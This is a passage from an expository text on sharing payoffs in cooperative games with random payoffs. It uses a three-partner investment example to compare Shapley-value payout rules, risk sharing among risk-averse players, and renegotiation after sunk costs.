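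Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, rely on additivity instead. They fit a simple function to the values of a sample of coalitions, calculate its Shapley value exactly, and use sampling only to estimate the Shapley value of the difference between the actual values and the function. A better fit leaves less to estimate. In tests on eight data sets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with random joining orders, and up to 3.4 times lower than with the best earlier method. With few samples, however, the version based on decision trees did worse than an older regression method.

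Even crude methods approximate the Shapley value closely when there are many similar players. *Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing* (2023) tested three methods on communities of up to 200 British households that share a wind turbine and a battery. The households fell into a few classes with identical demand within each class, so the exact shares could be calculated for comparison. The simplest method charges each household in proportion to what it adds to the cost when it joins last. It was about 5 per cent off for large consumers in a small community, but all three methods were within 1 per cent in communities of more than 100 households. An error of 1 per cent is small compared with a gap of 10 or 32 per cent from A's revenue alone.

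The revenue model is a more serious source of error. Partners often simulate the future by drawing at random from past results, and Jia and Pei show that this omits the variation between one pool of data and another. They tested a method that draws every simulated game from a single pool. It saves a great deal of data collection, but it measures only the spread given that pool. Suppose A has ten past periods on record and seven were good, which is not unusual for a firm with an even chance of a good period each time. Simulations based on that record would put O's expected share over the next ten periods at 350 instead of 310. This error of 40 is larger than the standard deviation of O's share, and running more simulations would not reduce it.

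## Rules for paying out when the realised total differs from the forecast

The partners in the two-period investment have expected shares of 30, 30 and 20, but half the time they have 120 or 40 to divide instead of 80. They need a payout rule, an agreement made in advance on what each partner receives in every state. Many payout rules give the same expected shares but differ in who gains or loses when the total is above or below the forecast.

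### Promising first and adjusting later

In Charnes and Granot's two-step procedure, which they developed further in *Coalitional and Chance-Constrained Solutions to n-Person Games, II*, the players promise each other definite amounts before anyone knows the state. Once they know the total, they change the promises in a way they can all accept.

The promises have to be realistic. As Grabisch and Lorenzini explain, Charnes and Granot pick a number α between 0 and 1 and require the promises xᵢ to add up to the matching quantile of the grand coalition's payoff:

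$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i=\min\{t:F_N(t)\ge\alpha\}$$

where F_N(t) is the probability that the total is at most t. A low α means cautious promises. In the investment, any α up to 1/4 gives promises that total 40, which the partners can always keep. An α above 1/4 and up to 3/4 gives promises that total 80, which they can keep with probability 3/4. A higher α gives promises that total 120, which they can keep only with probability 1/4.

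With α = 1/2, the promises add up to the median total. In the investment, the median equals the mean, but the two can differ. If A earned 100 in a period with probability 1/5 and 25 otherwise, its average would still be 40 per period, but its median total over two periods would be 50. The promises would then fall well short of the expected shares.

This condition leaves open how to divide the promised total. Charnes and Granot measure a coalition's complaint by the probability that it could earn more than its members' promises. They choose the promises that make the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. If the promises total 80, O and A have no complaint as long as their promises add up to at least 60, because the pair never earns more than that. So all divisions that give B at most 20, and nobody a negative amount, are equally good by this test. The Shapley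 value gives B 20, the most the test allows.

Granot's *Cooperative Games in Stochastic Characteristic Function Form* (1977) showed that the test selects a single set of promises if the coalitions' distribution functions are strictly increasing. The investment doesn't meet this condition because its total has only three possible values. A more serious weakness is that the test ignores how much more a coalition could earn. Under the test, a coalition that could earn 1 more than its promises with probability 0.5 has a stronger complaint than one that could earn 100 more with probability 0.4.

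For the second step, Granot suggested keeping the ratios between the promises. If the realised total is v(N) in state ω, player i receives

$$y_i=x_i\,\frac{v_\omega(N)}{\sum_{j\in N}x_j}$$

With promises of 30, 30 and 20, the partners receive one and a half times their promises when the total is 120, and half their promises when it is 40. O's promise of 30 therefore amounts to 3/8 of whatever the partners earn. The choice of α then affects the final payments only if it changes the ratios between the promises. The adjustment also assumes that the total is never negative, since the partner with the largest promise would bear the largest part of a loss.

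### Three rules with the same expected shares

Granot's adjustment always gives O and A 3/8 of the total each and B 1/4. The partners could instead use the state-by-state Shapley value, or A could pay O 30 and B 20 whatever the total and keep the rest. The table lists the payments to O, A and B in that order.

| Total | Probability | State by state | Fixed fractions | A takes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
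| 120 | 1/4 | 50, 50, 20 | 45, 45, 30 | 30, 70, 20 |
| 80 | 1/2 | 30, 30, 20 | 30, 30, 20 | 30, 30, 20 |
| 40 | 1/4 | 10, 10, 20 | 15, 15, 10 | 30, −10, 20 |
| Mean | | 30, 30, 20 | 30, 30, 20 | 30, 30, 20 |

Each rule has the form that Suijs and colleagues use, the expected share plus a fixed fraction of the difference between the realised and forecast totals. The state-by-state value fits this form only because nothing but A's revenue is uncertain. It did not fit in the earlier case where B earned less whenever A earned more, because A's and B's state-by-state shares varied while the total stayed the same.

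The standard deviation of the total is 28.3, and the partners' standard deviations add up to this under each rule. Under the state-by-state rule, O and A have 14.1 each and B has none. Under fixed fractions, O and A have 10.6 each and B has 7.1. When A takes the rest, A has the full 28.3. Partners who dislike risk to different degrees may want to trade it among themselves, but trading does not remove it.

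A can lose money only under the third rule, so O and B need to know that A could pay them in a bad state. Under this rule A receives 40 for each good period, minus a single deduction of 10, so it loses money only if every period is bad, however long the asset runs. Over ten independent periods, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. If the periods are always either all good or all bad, the chance is 1 in 2.

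The rules also differ in whether the cause of a loss affects who bears it. Suppose the partners earn 12 less than expected. Under the state-by-state rule, O and A lose 6 each if A's revenue caused the shortfall, and O and B lose 6 each if B's revenue did. If the building cost caused it, O loses 8 and the firms lose 2 each, as calculated earlier. Under the fixed-fractions rule, O and A lose 4.50 each and B loses 3, whatever the cause. When A takes the rest, A loses all 12, even if the shortfall came from B's revenue. This third rule therefore makes most sense when A's own business is the main source of uncertainty.

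### The information each rule requires

The partners can use the state-by-state value only if they know every coalition's payoff in the state that occurred. With an agreed formula, they can calculate these payoffs from just the two firms' revenues and the building cost. Without one, the calculation can be impractical. In *Online coalitional games for real-time payoff distribution with applications to energy markets*, Raja and Grammatico (2023) make this objection about electricity markets where coalition values change faster than anyone can calculate exact shares, and they propose algorithms that track the changing Shapley value to within a bounded error.

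Raja and Grammatico also reduce what each player has to know. In a joining order that starts with player i, every marginal contribution depends only on coalitions that contain i. Each player can therefore average the orders that start with that player, and the average of the players' results is the Shapley value. In the expected game of the investment, the three sets of results are:

| Orders starting with | O | A | B |
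|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| A | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 20 |

A never has to find out what O and B could earn without it, but O and B cannot tell from the method whether A was honest about the numbers it used.

Fixed fractions require much less information, because the partners calculate the expected shares once and then need to know only the total. Raja and Grammatico cite payout rules by Dario Bauso and Judith Timmer that use each coalition's average value over time, but object that participants in fast markets may not know those averages. When A takes the rest, O and B need no accounts from A and only have to check whether A has paid them.

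A rule that depends less on the accounts may depend more on the forecast. Suppose A knows that it has an even chance of a good period but persuades the others that the chance is only 0.4. The calculated expected shares become 26, 26 and 20. If A pays the others their calculated shares and keeps the rest, it pays out 46 instead of 50, and the true expected amount it keeps rises from 30 to 34.

With fixed fractions, A would prefer to exaggerate the chance. If the others believe it is 0.6, the expected shares become 34, 34 and 20 out of 88. A's fraction rises from 37.5 to 38.6 per cent, so A receives 30.9 on average. O gains the same amount as A, and B loses 1.8. Under the state-by-state value, neither lie changes any payment, because the calculation does not use the forecast.

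### Honesty and effort

After the money comes in, partners can still hide revenue or put in less work. Both temptations depend on the partner's share of each extra unit of revenue. The next table shows how much more a partner receives when revenue rises by 10.

| | State by state | Fixed fractions | A takes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if A's revenue rises | 5 | 3.75 | 10 |
| B, if B's revenue rises | 5 | 2.50 | 0 |
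| O, if either firm's revenue rises | 5 | 3.75 | 0 |

If A hides 10 of its revenue, it keeps the 10 but loses the amount in the first row. A therefore gains 5 under the state-by-state value, 6.25 with fixed fractions and nothing if it takes the rest. The third rule removes A's reason to cheat, but B would gain the full 10 at A's expense by hiding 10 of its own revenue.

The effects on effort are similar. Suppose A could run a sales campaign that costs 6 and brings in 10. The campaign would benefit the partnership, but A would pay for it only under the rule that gives A the rest. If the campaign cost 4.50, A would also run it under the state-by-state value, but not under fixed fractions. If O could spend 4 on maintenance and save a firm 10 in lost sales, O would do so only under the state-by-state value.

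No rule that pays out exactly what the partners earn can reward everyone in full. If A's sales depend on both A's campaign and O's maintenance, an extra unit of revenue can't go in full to both A and O. The state-by-state value splits it equally between the two partners who make that revenue possible and gives nothing to the third. This seems a sensible compromise if the partners can audit both firms. If they can't audit A, fixed payments to O and B are probably better, because A then gains nothing by hiding revenue. Fixed fractions are easy to explain and spread the risk widely, but they reward effort less than the state-by-state value in every row of the table.

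### Settling deviations in an energy community

Households that trade electricity among themselves face a version of this problem every day. In the Amsterdam community that González-Rueda and colleagues studied, the day-ahead market sets an internal price and each household's commitment. Once the actual amounts are known, a community manager divides what the group earned from the grid or owes to it.

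González-Rueda and colleagues compared the Shapley value, the nucleolus and a proportional rule as payout rules. Each rule gives a household what it would have received on its own plus a share of the gain from cancelling surpluses against shortfalls. If every household deviates from its forecast in the same direction, nothing cancels, so the three rules agree and each household settles its own deviation.

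Under the proportional rule, when the community as a whole has a surplus, households that are short cover their shortfall by buying from their neighbours at the internal price. Each household with a surplus sells the same proportion of it to the grid and the rest to the households that are short. If the community is short overall, the roles are reversed.

The choice of rule can make a large difference to a single household. In the hour discussed earlier, household 2 had sold 13.09 units to its neighbours but delivered only 11.25. Household 7 had agreed to take 3.18 units but needed only 0.85.

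| | On its own | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 2, short by 1.84 | 123.19 | 130.46 | 135.16 | 123.19 |
| Household 7, with 2.33 to spare | −24.45 | −20.02 | −24.45 | −13.87 |

The nucleolus gives household 7 none of the gain because there was more surplus than the community could use. The proportional rule gives household 2 nothing, for a less convincing reason. The internal price in that hour was 10.95, the same as the price of buying from the grid, so households that were short saved nothing by buying from their neighbours. If the internal price had been halfway between the prices for buying from and selling to the grid, the proportional rule would have split the gain equally between buyers and sellers. The internal price does not affect how the Shapley value or the nucleolus divides the gain.

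The Shapley value also spread the gains most evenly. González-Rueda and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households gain equally and approaches 1 if one household gains everything. The average over the day was 0.63 for the Shapley value, 0.72 for the proportional rule and 0.81 for the nucleolus, and the Shapley value had the lowest coefficient in every period with a gain to divide. The data cover only ten households on one day, so it is unclear how far this would hold elsewhere. An even spread is also not necessarily fair, since some households did much more than others to balance the community.

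The study takes the households' commitments as given, but the settlement rule could affect them. Household 2 received the internal price of 10.95 for every unit it had promised, including the 1.84 it never delivered. For each missing unit, it paid back only about 7.00 under the Shapley value and about 4.45 under the nucleolus. If it had promised exactly what it delivered, it would have received 123.19, instead of 130.46 under the Shapley value or 135.16 under the nucleolus. A household that expected its neighbours to have a surplus could therefore profit by promising more than it could supply. Under the proportional rule, Household 2 paid back the full 10.95 for each missing unit, so overselling gained it nothing in that hour.

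These numbers do not measure the gap between expected and realised Shapley shares, because the households committed to quantities of electricity and nobody calculated in advance what each could expect to receive from the settlement.

### Inventory games after demand is known

Research on shared inventories deals more directly with the difference between expected and realised games. Its standard example is a group of newspaper shops that order before they know their demand. *Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions* (2014) credits Alfred Müller and co-authors with a proof that the expected game has a stable division of the payoff whatever the distribution of demand. But Dror and colleagues report that the game played with realised demand may have no stable division.

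Suppose two shops each have 10 customers with probability 0.6 and otherwise none, independently of each other. An unsold copy costs 1, and so does a missed sale. Alone, each shop would order 10 copies and have an average cost of 4. If they order together, their best order is 10 copies in total, at an average cost of 5.20, so they save 2.80 on average compared with ordering separately.

On 36 per cent of days, however, both shops have customers. They are then 10 copies short, which costs them 10, although neither would have had a cost alone. No division of this cost leaves both shops as well off as they would have been separately, so the core of the realised game is empty. The state-by-state Shapley value charges each shop 5. Each also pays 5 on days when neither has customers. If only one has customers, the shop without any pays 5 to the other, which has in effect used the first shop's copies.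 The average charge is 2.60 per shop, half of the expected cost.

Dror and colleagues wanted shops that track their results daily to end up with a division suited to the expected game. They used a process devised by Ehud Lehrer, in which the players repeatedly face the same game and one player receives the entire budget each time. One version selects the recipient based on which coalitions have so far received less than they could claim, with more weight given to those further behind. The players' average receipts then approach the core, if it is not empty. In another version, they approach a least square value, one of a family of rules that includes the Shapley value.

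Dror and colleagues applied these processes to a sequence of inventory games, each based on more days of demand than the last, and concluded that the resulting divisions approach the core, or a least square value, of the expected game. Their argument for the newspaper shops mistakenly treats the cost at average demand as the average cost. The two shops' customers want 12 copies a day on average, so an order of 10 would cost 2 at average demand, but its average cost is 5.20. The mistake is easy to repair, because Dror and colleagues also prove a general version for any sequence of games whose coalition costs approach those of a game with a stable division, and the running averages of the shops' daily costs satisfy this condition.

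Even after this repair, the theorem only gives a division that the shops could calculate from their records, not a history of payments they actually made, because the process starts again with a new game for each number of days and runs for that many steps. For the Shapley value, a simpler method gives a stronger result. If the shops pay the state-by-state value every day, their average payment approaches the expected charge of 2.60. After 100 days, a shop's expected total payment is 260, with a standard deviation of 43.

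This convergence can fail if luck persists. Dror and colleagues also consider demand that is related from day to day but follows the same probabilities throughout. The long-run division may then be random, and only its mean equals the division in the expected game. This happens, for example, if a shop's location stays good or bad for as long as the shop exists, as A's might.

All these results assume that the shops share their stock once they know their demand. In *Repeated Newsvendor Game with Transshipments*, Huang and Sošić let each shop decide how much leftover stock or unmet demand to share. Their payout rule uses dual allocations, which price each item by its scarcity. Suppose one shop has 5 copies left and another needs 4. If the first shop offers all 5, copies are not scarce and it gets nothing for them. If it offers only 3, it gets the whole profit on them. Huang and Sošić find that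 shops withhold stock when they deal with each other only once, but that sharing can be self-enforcing if they do so repeatedly and care enough about the future.

The Shapley value does not have this problem. If each copy moved earns a profit of 1, the first shop receives 2 when it offers all its spare copies and 1.50 when it offers 3. With more shops, Young's monotonicity condition guarantees that offering another copy cannot reduce a shop's share, because it never reduces what the shop adds to any coalition. The guarantee does not extend to A's hidden revenue, because A keeps the money it hides, whereas a shop that hides a newspaper still has to dispose of it.

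## Players who dislike risk

O's expected share of the two-period investment is 30 whether the partners use the state-by-state value, fixed fractions, or a rule that lets A keep whatever remains after fixed payments. O would have no reason to prefer one of these rules if it cared only about averages. But a firm with a loan to repay may well prefer a sure 29 to a share that could be 50, 30 or 10, so the expected share doesn't measure what a contract is worth to that firm.

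### What playing a game is worth

Shapley originally wanted to find what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice, a utility function gives every prospect a number, and a person judges a lottery by the average of those numbers. The economist Alvin Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proved that the Shapley value is a utility function of this kind, but only for a player who is neutral to both ordinary risk and strategic risk.

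Ordinary risk is the risk in a lottery. A player who is neutral to it is indifferent between tossing a coin to decide which of two games to play and playing a single game in which each coalition's value is the average of its values in the two. Strategic risk comes from not knowing how bargaining with the other players will turn out. Suppose two players can collect a prize of 1, but only if they agree on how to divide it. A player who is neutral to strategic risk values this position the same as a sure 1/2, or a sure 1/3 if three players have to agree. A player who dislikes strategic risk would accept a smaller sure amount instead.

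The expected game of the investment consists of a prize of 20 that requires both O and A and a prize of 60 that requires all three partners. If each partner values a place in a two-player negotiation at 0.45 of the prize and a place in a three-player negotiation at 0.30, O and A each value the game at 0.45 × 20 + 0.30 × 60 = 27, and B values it at 0.30 × 60 = 18. These values total 72, which is 8 less than the combined prizes of 80, so the partners would together give up as much as 8 to avoid bargaining.

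Roth extended the idea to bargaining without side payments in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (1978), where a player's utility again depends on their attitude to strategic risk. In the chapter *The expected utility of playing a game* (1988), he recalls being unable to explain to a graduate class what comparisons the Shapley value allows if it is a utility. People with different preferences have different utility functions, so the formula has to represent a particular person's preferences.

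Kargin measures strategic risk by the standard deviation of a player's marginal contribution across joining orders. In the expected game, this is 36.1 for O and A and 28.3 for B. These figures are far larger than the 14.1 that A's uncertain revenue adds to O's state-by-state share. Kargin's players bear only part of the strategic risk, because each receives a weighted average of their contribution in one random order and their Shapley value. Under a contract that pays the Shapley value, the partners bear only ordinary risk, such as the chance that A has two bad periods.

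### The cost of risk to the three partners

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a player finds as good as a given random payoff. Suppose that each partner values a random payment Y at

$$\mathrm{CE}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[Y]-0.01\,\mathrm{Var}[Y]$$

The 0.01 is made up, like the other numbers in the example. The total payoff has a variance of 800, so a partner who bears a fraction r of the surprise (the difference between the actual total and its mean) loses 0.01 × 800r² = 8r² in value. The table compares four rules, all with expected shares of 30, 30 and 20.

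| | O | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the rest | 30 | 22 | 20 | 72 |
| State by state | 28 | 28 | 20 | 76 |
| Fixed fractions | 28.875 | 28.875 | 19.50 | 77.25 |
| Equal division of the surprise | 29.11 | 29.11 | 19.11 | 77.33 |

The partners do best as a group when each bears a third of the surprise, because each partner's cost of risk rises with the square of the fraction it bears. Under the state-by-state rule, O and A bear half each and B bears nothing. If O passed 1 per cent of the surprise to B, O would gain 0.079 and B would lose 0.0008.

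B would still refuse an equal division on these terms, since its certainty equivalent would fall from 20 to 19.11. O and A would each gain 1.11, however, so they can afford to pay B for taking on some of their risk. B needs at least 0.89 in total, and O and A would pay up to 2.22. If they pay 0.67 each, everyone gains the same amount:

| | O | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment if the total is 120 | 42.67 | 42.67 | 34.67 |
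| Payment if the total is 80 | 29.33 | 29.33 | 21.33 |
| Payment if the total is 40 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Certainty equivalent | 28.44 | 28.44 | 20.44 |

Each partner is now 0.44 better off than under the state-by-state rule. B's expected share has risen to 21.33 because B earns 1.33 for providing what is in effect insurance. No contract of this kind can satisfy all the axioms that single out the state-by-state shares, because under those axioms B neither gains nor loses from a surprise it does nothing to cause.

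Sharing the risk gains only 1.33 in total, and it could easily lose the partnership more than that. If A takes a third of the surprise, it keeps only 3.33 of each extra 10 it brings in. So it would not run the sales campaign that costs 4.50 and brings in 10, which it would run under the state-by-state rule. The partnership would lose 5.50, about four times what it gained by sharing the risk.

Sharing risk matters more when A's good or bad results tend to persist from one period to the next. The gain from equal division is 0.01 times the variance of the total, divided by six. Over ten periods, with an expected total of 640, the gain is 6.67 if A's results are independent across periods and 66.7 if they are perfectly correlated.

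### A model with side payments

In *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs* (1995; journal version 1999), Suijs, Borm and colleagues built a general model of such contracts. They objected that Charnes and Granot's earlier model assumes nobody minds risk. In their own model, every player has preferences over random payoffs, and each coalition first chooses an action, such as a production plan or a portfolio. Each member then receives a fixed amount plus a fraction of the difference between the coalition's actual and expected payoff. The fractions cannot be negative, so no member can bet against the coalition's own project. A member whose fixed amount is negative pays the others on average.

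A coalition's best action can depend on how its members feel about risk. If O and A built as a pair, they would expect 20 and split a surprise with a variance of 800. At the assumed rate of 0.01, this risk would reduce the value of building by 4, so they would build. At a rate of 0.06, it would reduce the value by 24, and they would be better off leaving the site empty.

Marginal contributions also become ambiguous in this model. Suppose O enters first and A second. O had nothing before A joined, so it must end up with a payoff it values at 0. It could receive 0 for certain, or it could bear half the surprise in return for a fixed 2. In the first case, A is left with a mean of 20 and the whole surprise, a payoff worth 12 to A. In the second, A has a mean of 18 and half the surprise, which together are worth 16 to A. Both arrangements leave O as well off as before, so A has no single marginal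 contribution to average. Suijs and colleagues left open how to define a Shapley value for their model, and Timmer and colleagues report that Suijs later tried to extend the value to it and failed, partly because of this ambiguity.

### Turning the random game into an ordinary one

Suijs and Borm (1996), in *Cooperative Games with Stochastic Payoffs*, consider players for whom adding a sure amount to a random payoff raises its certainty equivalent by the same amount. They prove that a division among such players is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would make everybody better off, exactly when it maximizes the sum of their certainty equivalents. The proof uses side payments like those O and A made to B. If another division has a larger sum, the players can adopt its fractions, use fixed payments to return everyone to their old certainty equivalent, and share what is left.

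Each coalition is then worth the largest sum of certainty equivalents it can achieve, which gives an ordinary game. In the investment, OA is worth 20 − 4 = 16, OB is worth 0 and all three partners are worth 77.33. Shapley's rule gives O and A 8 each from the 16 and splits the other 61.33 equally among the three, for shares of 28.44, 28.44 and 20.44. These are the certainty equivalents in the contract with side payments. O and A split the surprise equally as a pair, and adding B lowers the cost of bearing it from 4 to 2.67. B gets a third of that saving, as with any gain that requires all three.

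Suijs and Borm prove that a division of the random payoff is in the core exactly when its certainty equivalents are in the core of the ordinary game. The state-by-state shares are therefore outside the core for these risk-averse partners, although 30, 30 and 20 are in the core of the expected game. No smaller group would gain by leaving, but all three partners could do better with another contract.

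### How much depends on the measure of risk

Suijs and Borm use the standard deviation instead of the variance in one of their examples. Using it here would remove the whole gain from sharing A's risk. The partners' standard deviations add up to 28.3 under every rule in the comparison, so if each partner subtracted a tenth of the standard deviation from the mean, the certainty equivalents would total 77.17 however they divided the surprise. The variance is more plausible here, because taking on a very small part of a risk should lower a partner's certainty equivalent by almost nothing relative to the size of that part. Under exponential utility, a standard form that satisfies Suijs and Borm's conditions, O's state-by-state share is worth 28.01 with a matching dislike of risk, close to the 28 in the table.

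With other preferences, it is best to concentrate the risk on one player. Suijs and colleagues study players who value a payoff at some quantile, such as the amount it has a 10 per cent chance of falling below. The player who uses the highest quantile should then bear all the risk. So should a partner who does not mind risk. If O were a large fund that did not mind risk, it could guarantee A 30 and B 20 and keep the rest, and the certainty equivalents would total 80. But with a guaranteed payment, A would have no reason to work harder or to report its revenue honestly.

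Formulas based on the mean and the spread can also give unreasonable values when the stakes are high. Suijs and colleagues point out that a player who strongly dislikes spread could prefer a payoff between 0 and 2 to one between 0 and 6. The formula for the three partners has the same defect. If the investment ran for forty periods and A's results were all good or all bad, the state-by-state rule would give O either 1,760 or 960. The mean is 1,360 and the variance is 160,000, so the formula gives this share a value of −240, although O is certain to receive at least 960.

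Attitudes to risk are also harder to check than revenues, so B could gain by overstating its aversion to risk. Suppose it reports a rate of 0.02 when its true rate is 0.01. The best contract for the stated preferences would then give B a fifth of the surprise and a fixed 20.91. B's true certainty equivalent would rise from 20.44 to 20.59, while O's and A's would fall to 28.27.

*Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players and application to multiple newsvendors* (2024) uses second-order stochastic dominance, which doesn't require exact rates. One payoff dominates another if no risk-averse person who goes by expected utility would prefer the other. When the mean is 30 in both cases, bearing a third of the surprise dominates bearing half of it. But after O pays B 0.67, O's mean payoff is only 29.33, and a partner who hardly minded risk would reject the contract, so dominance doesn't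 determine whether O should accept it.

### Contracts without side payments

Fixed payments between players are not always realistic. Timmer and colleagues give the example of a bankrupt firm that has only shares and options left. Its creditors may agree to divide the portfolio, but they are unlikely to pay each other cash as well. Timmer and colleagues therefore allow only multiples of the random payoff, so a contract is a list of percentages. Muller (2018), in *Applications of stochastic cooperative game theory to renewable energy prediction problems*, applies this model to owners of wind and solar plants who pay fines when their output differs from the forecast. Muller chose it partly because the calculations are easier and suspects that real partners would find such contracts easier to accept.

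Without side payments, marginal contributions are unique again, because for each player exactly one multiple of a coalition's payoff is as good as what the player had before. This requires that players always prefer a larger multiple, which the variance formula does not guarantee. It also requires that coalition payoffs are never negative, so it does not apply to the investment, where OA can lose 20.

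Timmer and colleagues work through a case with three creditors who claim 200, 180 and 100 from a portfolio that will be worth 200, 300 or 400, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A coalition's payoff is what is left after all other creditors are paid in full. Creditor 1 values a payoff at its mean, while creditors 2 and 3 value it at its best outcome.

Suppose the creditors join in numerical order. Creditor 1 alone would get 40 on average. The first two together would get 200 on average, so creditor 1 accepts a fifth of their joint payoff and creditor 2 keeps four fifths. When creditor 3 joins, the first two convert their shares into fractions of the whole portfolio. Creditor 1's 40 is 2/15 of the portfolio's mean payoff of 300. Creditor 2 has four fifths of a payoff that could reach 300, or up to 240, which is 3/5 of the portfolio's highest possible payoff of 400. Creditor 3 gets the remaining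 4/15.

The average over all six orders gives the creditors 34.6, 43.9 and 21.5 per cent. If all three valued payoffs at their mean, they would get 42.8, 36.9 and 20.3 per cent. Creditor 2 gains from its optimism because alone it would get 100 in the unlikely case that the portfolio does very well, and otherwise nothing. In general, players do better under this method if they place a high value on what they could get without the others, relative to the joint payoff. A cautious player could therefore benefit instead if its outside payoff were safe.

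### Three versions of the Shapley value

The average over joining orders is called the marginal value. Timmer and colleagues also adapt two other formulas for the Shapley value, both based on dividends. A group's dividend is what it earns beyond the dividends of the smaller groups inside it. In an ordinary game, splitting a dividend equally among a group's members gives each the same average amount as handing it all to one member chosen at random. With random payoffs, the result can depend on whether players split a dividend before or after converting it into a fraction of the grand coalition's payoff.

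Let Δ with the subscript T be the dividend of group T, and let αᵢ(Y) be the fraction of the grand coalition's payoff that player i finds as good as Y. The fractions that player i receives are

$$\text{dividend value: }\sum_{T\ni i}\alpha_i\!\left(\frac{\Delta_T}{|T|}\right)\qquad\text{selector value: }\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\alpha_i(\Delta_T)}{|T|}$$

Under the dividend value, each member converts an equal part of the group's dividend. Dividends are calculated in the same way for the selector value, but one member of each group converts the whole dividend, and the formula averages over all ways of selecting those members.

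Timmer and colleagues compare the three values in a game where a single player earns nothing, any pair earns 1 for certain, and all three players together earn a random amount. Their paper gives the range of this amount as 3 to 7, but the results fit a range of 2 to 3, which they use in a companion paper. Players 1 and 3 judge the random amount by its mean, 2.5, so each finds a sure 1 as good as 40 per cent of that amount. Player 2 finds a sure 1 as good as 50 per cent of it and a sure 0.5 as good as 44.5 per cent.

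| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | 0.317 | 0.367 | 0.317 | 1 |
| Dividend value | 0.170 | 0.661 | 0.170 | 1 |
| Selector value | 0.170 | 0.270 | 0.170 | 0.609 |

Player 2 belongs to two pairs. Under the dividend value, it converts half of each pair's 1 separately, which gives 44.5 per cent twice, or 89.1 per cent. Under the selector value, it converts the whole 1 and takes half the result, which gives 25 per cent twice, or 50 per cent. When players split the pairs' dividends before converting them, the dividends add up to more than the whole payoff, so the dividend of all three players is negative and each player loses another 23 per cent. That loss is the right size for the dividend value but too large for the selector value, which leaves 39 per cent of the payoff undistributed.

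The example proves that the three values can differ, but player 2's preferences are hard to believe. Since the total is at least 2, 44.5 per cent of it always pays at least 0.89, yet player 2 finds this no better than a sure 0.5. If player 2 is instead cautious and counts on only the minimum total of 2, a sure 1 is still as good as 50 per cent of the total, but a sure 0.5 is as good as 25 per cent. The marginal value stays the same, while the dividend and selector values are both 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. For preferences like these, the choice between the values matters much less.

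### Which properties the three values keep

All three values satisfy symmetry and the null player axiom. Symmetry is weaker than before, because two players are guaranteed equal fractions only if they have the same preferences as well as the same contributions. The marginal and dividend values are always efficient. The selector value is guaranteed to be efficient if every player's preferences are linear, which means that doubling a multiple of a payoff doubles its worth to the player. Preferences based on the mean are linear, and so are quantile-based preferences as Timmer and colleagues define them. With linear preferences, splitting before or after conversion makes no difference, so the dividend and selector values coincide.

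The marginal value also satisfies Young's strong monotonicity condition if preferences are linear, but can violate it otherwise. In one of Timmer and colleagues' examples, a player receives either 10 or 20 per cent of the total, depending on the joining order, in each of two games. These fractions are worth 9 and 20 to the player in the first game, and 8 and 16 in the second, so the first game is better in either order. But the marginal value gives the player the average fraction, 15 per cent, which is worth 11 in the first game and 12 in the second.

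Non-linear preferences can also make the marginal value unstable. In the game where each pair earns 1, the division from each joining order is in the core, but the average of these divisions is not. Players 1 and 2 receive fractions worth 0.79 and 0.16 to them, so both would do better by leaving and sharing a sure 1. This cannot happen in an ordinary game, because the average of any core divisions is also in the core. Timmer and colleagues prove that it cannot happen with linear preferences either.

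If all players have identical linear preferences, the three values coincide. The players then agree on what each coalition's payoff is worth, so they can apply the ordinary Shapley value to those numbers and turn the shares into percentages. If they all value payoffs by their mean, this is the fixed-fractions rule. For such players, Timmer and colleagues prove that no other solution is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic.

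The three values also coincide for any two players, even if their preferences differ and are not linear. Each player receives the fraction of the joint payoff that is as good as working alone, plus half of what remains. If a pianist finds playing alone as good as 40 per cent of a duo's earnings and a violinist finds it as good as 30 per cent, they get 55 and 45 per cent. This is the only efficient solution in which both players gain the same additional fraction by cooperating. The result does not cover three partners with different attitudes to risk, so they would have to agree on which value to use as well as on the coalition payoffs.

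## Keeping the agreed shares as the investment unfolds

Partners who have agreed on total shares still have to decide how much each of them gets in each period. They pay for the asset at the start and earn revenue in both periods. Once the asset exists, the Shapley value of what is left of the investment changes, so a partner may want to renegotiate halfway through.

### After the partners have paid for the building

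Suppose O, A and B divide each period's net income in the ratio of their expected shares, which gives O and A 3/8 each and B 1/4. In the first period they expect to earn 70 and pay 60 for the asset. That leaves 10, of which O and A expect 3.75 each and B expects 2.50. In the second period they expect to divide 70, with 26.25 each for O and A and 17.50 for B. Over the two periods, O and A expect 30 each and B expects 20, as agreed.

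At the start of the second period, O asks to recalculate. The 60 is now a sunk cost, and any coalition that includes O keeps the asset. O and A can expect 40 from it, O and B can expect 30, and all three can expect 70. For the remaining investment, the Shapley value splits the 40 equally between O and A and the 30 equally between O and B, giving O 35, A 20 and B 15. Adding the first period's amounts gives expected totals of 38.75, 23.75 and 17.50, so O gains 8.75 at the firms' expense.

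O gains because it needs each firm less than before. When the asset still had to be built, O and B could only break even without A, but now they can earn 30. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Under the original plan, O and A would together receive 52.50 in the second period, and O and B would receive 43.75. Either pair would earn less on its own, so O is not threatening to leave. O only wants to apply the rule that everyone accepted at the start. A and B can reply that everyone already applied it to the whole investment and agreed to keep the result, which is a good answer if a court will enforce the agreement. Zaccour (2007), in *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games*, doubts that partners can count on this, given how many spouses, business partners and countries end up in court over their agreements.

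The recalculated shares also depend on who controls the finished asset. If all three partners had to consent to running it, each would get 23.33 in the second period, and the expected totals would be 27.08, 27.08 and 25.83. B would then be the one asking to recalculate.

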